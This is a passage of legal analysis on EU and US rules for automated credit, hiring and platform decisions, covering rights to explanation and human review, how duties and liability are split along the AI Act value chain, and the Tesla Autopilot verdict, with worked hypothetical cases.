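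Austria's new consumer credit law starts on 20 November 2026, according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reports that Spain had not approved its reform by that date. A borrower in Vienna can therefore rely on the new right, while a borrower in Madrid may have to rely on the GDPR, which helps only if the refusal was solely automated. Spanish courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite a statute to match it.

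### Why a review depends on an explanation

Someone who does not know why a lender refused her can ask it to reconsider, but cannot point out what it got wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on this connection between knowing the reasons for a decision and being able to contest it.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness as too low. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had told her too little about the logic of the assessment, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to act. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

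The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to one's data, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. People need to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they can effectively give their view or contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data about them would have changed the result.

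That method is useful, but it lets the company choose which difference to mention. Suppose a lender tells a borrower that she would have qualified with another €400 of monthly income. This may be true, but it does not help her if the real problem is that the lender counted someone else's debt as hers. She also needs to see the data the lender used, which Article 15 lets her request.

The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court did not require companies to disclose every trade secret to customers, but a company that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority. This is a sensible compromise, but an applicant who needs a loan soon may not be able to wait for a court's decision.

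Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

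Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 applies even if a person made the final decision. It would therefore help the warehouse applicant even if a recruiter had spent twelve seconds approving her refusal. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds less for borrowers than for job applicants. It also depends on the postponed high-risk rules, so the warehouse applicant probably cannot use it before December 2027.

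Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation but not to a review. She could learn that the software had penalised her career gap and still have no right under the AI Act to make the employer reconsider.

### One refused loan

Suppose a nurse in Vienna asks an online lender for €6,000 to buy a used car. The lender's software refuses her within a minute because a credit agency's file links her to an unpaid €900 phone bill. The bill belongs to a previous tenant of her flat who has the same surname.

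She first needs to know that she can ask for a review. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the lender must tell her without delay that it has refused her. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her that it did so, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. If the lender only emails its regret that it "cannot make an offer at this time", she learns none of this, and she may assume that she earns too little and give up. In Colorado, a lender would have 30 days to describe the software's role, and by then she might have stopped looking for a car.

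If she does receive notice, she needs a reason she can check. "Insufficient score" is accurate but gives her nothing to dispute. If the lender tells her about the €900 bill, she can show that she moved into the flat after the phone company issued it. But if the agency sent the lender only a score, the lender may not know about the bill, in which case she would have to ask the agency. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency may itself have made the automated decision.

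The review can still fail if the reviewer lacks authority. An employee might believe her but have no power to approve anyone whose score is below the lender's threshold. The employee can then only express sympathy and wait for the agency to correct its file. The Platform Work Directive allows a similar problem, because it requires the contact person to have the authority to discuss and clarify a decision, but not necessarily to reverse it.

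In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, is more specific. It asks organisations to make reviewers independent, train them, give them a manageable caseload, and log each override with the reasons for it. It also suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree with the AI. A lender could plant a file like the nurse's among real requests and check whether the reviewer notices the wrong bill and can get the refusal changed.

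These are expectations and suggestions, whereas Article 22(3) itself sets no standard for the reviewer. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues more broadly that neither law covers the quality of human overseers in enough detail, and calls for organisations to assess continuously whether human control works. The criticism seems fairer for the GDPR than for the AI Act, which at least requires overseers to have competence, training and authority.

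Finally, the lender may reverse the refusal too late. The Consumer Credit Directive sets no deadline for the review, and the GDPR allows a month, which the lender can extend by two more for a complex request. The seller of the car is unlikely to wait that long. If the nurse borrows the €6,000 elsewhere at 18% instead of 8%, she could pay up to €600 more in interest in the first year, which she will not get back if the original lender later offers her the loan.

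Timing matters even more to a driver locked out of an app, because they lose income every day. The Platform Work Directive does not require the platform to restore the account during a review. If the platform cannot put right a decision that infringed the driver's rights, it must offer adequate compensation, which could cover lost earnings. Neither Article 22(3) nor the credit directive's review right includes such a duty, although people can claim compensation under the GDPR for harm caused by a breach of that regulation.

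Small failures at each stage add up. If notice, explanation, authority and timing each work for 80% of the people who reach that stage, only about 41% get through all four. A proper review may still end in another refusal, because the applicant only has a right to have someone reconsider the loan application.

### How much a rarely used right can do

Critics object that review on request helps the few who ask and leaves the system's other errors in place. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10% ask for a review and reviewers correct 60% of those cases, 940 people are still wrongly refused.

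There are few public figures on how often people use Article 22(3), but appeals in American health insurance give some idea of the problem. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of denials of treatment requests in Medicare Advantage, the private form of Medicare. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered, so appeals changed fewer than one in ten denials overall. The figures include decisions made by people as well as software, and people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not.

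Simet and Bacciarelli report a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. This suggests that wrongful deactivation was common among these workers, but the figures do not show how many used a formal review or how long they waited.

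People may also be afraid to complain. In research across a dozen countries, drivers told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Such drivers may also hesitate to challenge the platform. The Platform Work Directive prohibits retaliation against workers who use their rights under it. If a worker shows facts suggesting that a platform closed an account for this reason, the platform must generally prove that it had a different reason. Representatives can also request reviews on workers' behalf, which helps people who lack the time or language skills to do it themselves.

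Defenders of the right reply that complaints can reveal faults that monitoring misses. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 people in a month, 50 of them because of bills that belong to previous tenants. The overall refusal rate will hardly change. If staff check a random sample of 200 refusals, there is about a 60% chance that it contains none of the 50. Even if it contains one, the bill may look genuine to someone who has only the lender's data. If five of the 50 people complain, the lender receives five accounts of the same mistake from people who know the bills are not theirs.

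The reply is convincing for errors that the affected person can recognise, but much weaker for discrimination, which an applicant can rarely detect from her own file. Complaints also come disproportionately from people who understand their rights and have time to use them. A fault that mainly affects recent immigrants, for example, might produce few complaints even if it is common.

Complaints help other people only if the organisation looks for the cause. A lender could correct the same mistake in five files without noticing that it was repeated. Under the Platform Work Directive, when a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must also take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or ceasing to use it. Article 22(3) of the GDPR contains no similar duty, although the regulation's general rules on accuracy and fairness should lead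 a careful lender to search for other borrowers with the same problem.

Regulators can also look for the cause, as the Dutch authority did after French drivers jointly complained about Uber. The Platform Work Directive makes joint action easier by requiring states to let representatives and organisations with a legitimate interest bring proceedings for several workers at once.

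## Who owes which duty, and who pays when oversight fails

Suppose a regulator investigates complaints about a hiring tool and finds that it rejected many qualified applicants. The employer says it used the tool as sold. The vendor blames the general-purpose model underneath, and the company that trained the model says it never meant it for hiring. All three could be right, so the AI Act gives separate duties to each party in the value chain, which runs from the suppliers of data, models, components and finished systems to the deployer.

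### What each company must pass on

A recruiter can interpret a score only if the vendor has told the employer what it means. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's purpose, the accuracy a deployer can expect, anything that could reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also explain how to interpret the output.

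The instructions must also describe any "known or foreseeable" circumstance in which using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the current text from Osborne Clarke. A vendor that should have foreseen a problem for people with career gaps has this duty even if it never tested its tool on them. Colorado's new law is more lenient because it requires developers to disclose only the limitations they know about.

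The vendor depends in turn on the model maker. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them enough information for a "good understanding" of what the models can and cannot do. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined whether this information is enough for a hiring tool. Working with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for vendors. They argue that a vendor may lack the information to answer some of the questions.

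Only regulators get the model maker's detailed account of how it trained the model and why it made key design choices. Vendors get a shorter, more general version, from which the model maker can withhold trade secrets. A voluntary EU code of practice provides a standard form for the information, but Punzi and colleagues think most of the information gap remains.

This gap is more serious for some duties than for others. A vendor can test for bias without knowing how the model was trained, for example by removing one fact at a time from a CV and seeing how the score changes. Explaining a particular applicant's score is harder, because some of the best methods need access to the model's internal calculations. The vendor also needs to know when the model maker changes the model, since earlier test results may no longer hold.

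Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A small provider may have little power to negotiate these terms with a large model maker. The Commission's AI Office can publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, but Punzi and colleagues report that it had not done so when they wrote.

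Suppliers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, do not need a written agreement with the vendor. On that wording, a vendor that downloads an open general-purpose model needs a written agreement with its maker. But the Act exempts makers of open models from documenting them for vendors, except for the most powerful models. It is therefore unclear what the agreement would have to contain, or whether a standard licence would be enough.

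Article 25(4) also does not mention data. If a company sells the vendor payroll records for training, the vendor is still responsible for the records' quality under Article 10, whatever the seller promised.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

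A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An employer probably makes one if it retrains a hiring tool on its own past hires, but probably not if it raises the cut-off score within a range the instructions allow.

The rule on changing a system's purpose could surprise employers. Suppose a personnel manager asks a general office chatbot to rank sixty CVs. The chatbot's maker did not sell it as a hiring tool, so by using it as one, the employer may have become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have to test the system for bias, document it and complete a conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements), and few employers could do that for a chatbot.

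When the duties move to a new provider, the original provider must normally help it by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms. That seems fair to the company, which cannot follow what every customer does, but applicants then depend on the party least able to check the tool.

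### Automation bias and the employer's workplace

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this division of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. Psychologists have linked it to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty, the social environment and whether people have to account for their decisions. The overseer's employer has much more influence over these than the provider, which mainly controls the screen design and the instructions.

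Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that vendors will treat the duty as a matter of notification, putting a sentence about over-reliance in the manual and doing nothing else. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a vendor must also find out whether its warnings work. A vendor worried about fines might instead go too far and design a screen that casts doubt on every output. The employer would then bear the loss when its staff rejected good recommendations.

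Article 26 corrects part of the imbalance, although it does not mention automation bias. It requires overseers to have competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible to read these rules together with Article 14, so that employers must also raise awareness of the bias insofar as they control its causes. This reading is convincing for training, because a recruiter who has never heard of automation bias is hardly competent to oversee a system that gives advice.

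Workload is harder to address through a duty to raise awareness of automation bias. A recruiter who knows all about the bias may still follow every score when 300 applications are waiting. Cutting the pile to 100 would probably help, but it would not make the recruiter more aware, so the duty does not clearly require it, though the words "necessary support" might.

The vendor can also close the gap through its instructions, which Article 26(1) requires the employer to follow. If the instructions prescribe at least four minutes for each application, an employer that allows 24 seconds breaks the Act. In law, the mismatch is therefore smaller than Laux and Ruschemeier suggest. But such a minimum makes the vendor's product more expensive to use, and a competitor may leave it out.

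When a recruiter approves a bad score, a regulator may struggle to tell whether the screen's design or the recruiter's workload was the cause. Comparing employers that use the same screen could help. If recruiters at ten companies all approve bad scores, the vendor's design is the likelier cause. If it happens at only one company, the regulator should look at how that company organises the work.

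### Under data protection law, the controller answers

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, meaning whoever determines why and how to process personal data. An employer that decides to score its applicants is a controller even if it wrote none of the software. If the tool makes solely automated decisions without a valid exception, the employer breaches Article 22, and it is no defence that the vendor designed the tool that way.

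A vendor that runs the tool on the employer's behalf is normally a "processor", with narrower duties such as keeping the data secure and following the employer's instructions. It becomes a controller if it uses applicants' data for its own purposes, such as training the next version of the tool. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a company that sends the employer finished scores may also be making the decisions itself.

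Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, without a specific contract, the AI Act's oversight duties do not make the vendor and the employer joint controllers, because a company that only supplies a tool has no influence on how each customer processes data with it. An employer can therefore be liable under the GDPR for a bias that only the vendor could have found. This is hard on the employer but helps the applicant, who knows the employer's name and may never have heard of the vendor. The employer can try to recover its losses from the vendor if their contract allows it.

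Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own violations to someone else. A vendor cannot, for example, make an employer promise to pay for the vendor's breaches. This protects small employers in particular, since they often have to accept a vendor's standard terms. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent, and Article 25 expressly allows for contracts that divide the duties differently when a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system.

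### One hiring tool and three breaches

Suppose it is 2029 and the high-risk duties apply. The warehouse employer uses a scoring tool that its vendor built on a general-purpose model. The vendor retunes the model on 40,000 old hiring decisions, nearly all about people with unbroken careers, and sends the update to its customers. The employer's recruiters have had no training and approve almost every refusal. Over six months, the employer turns away 100 qualified applicants, most of them with career gaps. The model maker's tests had shown that the general-purpose model gives lower scores to CVs with gaps, but the maker did not tell the vendor.

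Because the vendor trained the model further, Article 10 required it to check the 40,000 decisions for bias. If the vendor had used the model unchanged, Article 10 would have covered only its testing data. If the vendor did not plan for the retuning in its original assessment of the tool, the retuning is probably a substantial modification. In that case, the vendor had to assess the tool again before releasing it.

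| Party | Duties it probably broke | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Giving vendors a good understanding of the model's limitations (Article 53) | Its internal test results, and the documentation it sent to the vendor |
| Vendor | Checking its training data for bias (Article 10) and describing foreseeable risks in the instructions (Article 13) | The 40,000 decisions, tests of the tool before and after the update, and the dated instructions |
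| Employer | Assigning competent, trained overseers (Article 26(2)) and monitoring the tool (Article 26(5)) | Training records, daily targets, the time spent on each refusal, and selection rates |

The model maker is the least certain to have breached its duty. A "good understanding" of a model does not require a list of every flaw, and the model maker could argue that it did not expect anyone to use the model for hiring. That argument fails if the model maker's written agreement with the vendor mentions hiring.

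To find out what caused the refusals, an investigator could run the same 100 applications through the version of the tool from before the update. Suppose it selects 80. The investigator could also mix the 100 files with others and give them to trained recruiters who have enough time. Suppose they overturn 60 of the refusals.

If the two results are unrelated, 48 of the applicants would have got through as long as either the vendor or the employer had done its job. Another 32 would have got through only if the vendor had done its job, and 12 only if the employer had. The remaining 8 would have failed anyway. Each company can truthfully say that the other could have prevented most of the harm, but the AI Act doesn't excuse either of them for that reason.

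Some of this evidence may not last. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but the employer may be able to delete the tool's logs after six months. An applicant who complains in the seventh month might be able to prove how the tool worked but not how long anyone spent reviewing her refusal.

### Fines

National authorities can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines also apply to a failure to make the written agreement with a supplier or to help a new provider. For small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

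A company's size can affect its fine more than its share of the blame does. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million. A small vendor with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000, even if its update harmed applicants at dozens of companies. Authorities setting the fine must consider how many people the breach affected, whether the company was negligent, and what measures it had in place.

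The Commission, not a national authority, fines makers of general-purpose models. The maximum is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

The employer could also face a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, if the refusals were solely automated. None of the fines goes to the rejected applicants.

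### Compensation

A job applicant seeking compensation usually has to rely on civil law. *AI Liability in Europe* (Botero Arcila, 2023) explains that victims in EU countries typically have to show that they suffered harm, that someone was at fault, and that the fault caused the harm. Botero Arcila asks who should pay when a hiring tool discriminates while a personnel professional is supervising it: the developer, the company that bought the tool, or the professional's employer. An applicant will struggle to prove a case against any of them, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence.

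The EU has made it easier to claim against manufacturers for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. The directive now covers software and AI systems, as ISRM's *oversight is the job judgement is what makes it real* points out. A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume some of these elements in difficult cases.

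The directive will do little for the rejected applicants. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive also targets manufacturers and others who supply products, so an employer is not liable under it for failing to train its recruiters. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system is therefore in a much better position than a carer who is refused a job because of a faulty hiring tool.

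In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, they could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. A deployer's fault could have been failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

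Even that directive might not have helped the applicants, because its preamble excluded harm that resulted from a human assessment when the AI system had only given advice. The employer could have argued that its recruiters made the decisions, the same argument that the word "solely" makes possible under Article 22.

The applicants' best claims are therefore probably against the employer, under the GDPR or discrimination law. If the tool's treatment of career gaps puts women at a disadvantage, a rejected woman can present facts that suggest indirect discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. She does not have to work out which company introduced the bias.

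### When the reviewer is at fault

The recruiter who approved the refusals could also be blamed, and might become what Elish called a moral crumple zone. A 2026 paper by Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a test for when civil law should hold such a person at fault, using Spain and France as examples. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) lists the four conditions for effective human control: access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real opportunity to contradict it, and effective power to intervene. A court should also ask whether the person used this control.

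The warehouse recruiter could open each CV and formally overturn a refusal. But nobody had explained what the score measured, and the daily target left almost no time to disagree with it. The recruiter therefore fails at least two of the four conditions and should probably not be held at fault. A trained recruiter who had four minutes for each file but never opened one would meet all the conditions, and it would be fair to blame them.

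The test resembles Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, but it leaves out the overseer's intentions. That omission seems right for civil liability. A recruiter who had real control but hurried to earn a bonus is still careless towards the applicant, although the bonus is also a reason to examine the employer's conduct.

To establish liability, a claimant must show both that oversight was poor and that it caused a loss. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for losing an opportunity. Suppose a proper review would have given an applicant a 60% chance of an interview, and one in five people interviewed gets the job. She has lost a 12% chance of the job. If the job was worth €10,000 more to her than her next best option, her claim is worth €1,200, which may be less than the cost of suing.

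If the recruiter lacked control, the court has to identify who controlled the conditions that mattered, because liability does not automatically pass to the employer or vendor. In the hiring case, that would be the vendor for the update and the employer for the training and the daily target. Silva Urdaneta regards Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act as relevant to how much care civil law expects, but not as liability rules themselves.

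*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar view from a technical perspective. It finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the control of the people involved, and warns that the law should avoid "scapegoating" them.

### A jury divides the blame

In August 2025 a Miami jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which made the system he had to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge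 upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*).

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which was Tesla's share of total losses of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

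According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car did not block Autopilot on roads like the one in Key Largo, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. Of these features, the camera most clearly supports human oversight. Uber's test car in Arizona had a similar weakness, and after its fatal crash the company settled with the victim's family while prosecutors charged the driver, according to JOLT Digest.

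The Chamber replies that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had therefore overridden the system, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for things that are not there. The point about the accelerator is strong, because a driver who takes over the speed also takes over much of the responsibility. But a camera might have warned McGee to look up, regardless of who was controlling the speed. General Motors had since 2017 sold a system that had such a camera and worked only on mapped highways, so at least two of the features were available, though uncommon.

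In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver mainly responsible. This reason is weak, because a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if someone else contributed more to the crash.

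Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce what Tesla owes from about $243 million to $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

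European law would divide the compensation differently. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability to a victim is not reduced when a third party, such as the driver, also contributed to the harm. If a court found the car defective, injured bystanders could claim their whole loss from the manufacturer, which would then have to recover the driver's share. In the Florida case, McGee's share came to about $86 million, which very few drivers could pay.
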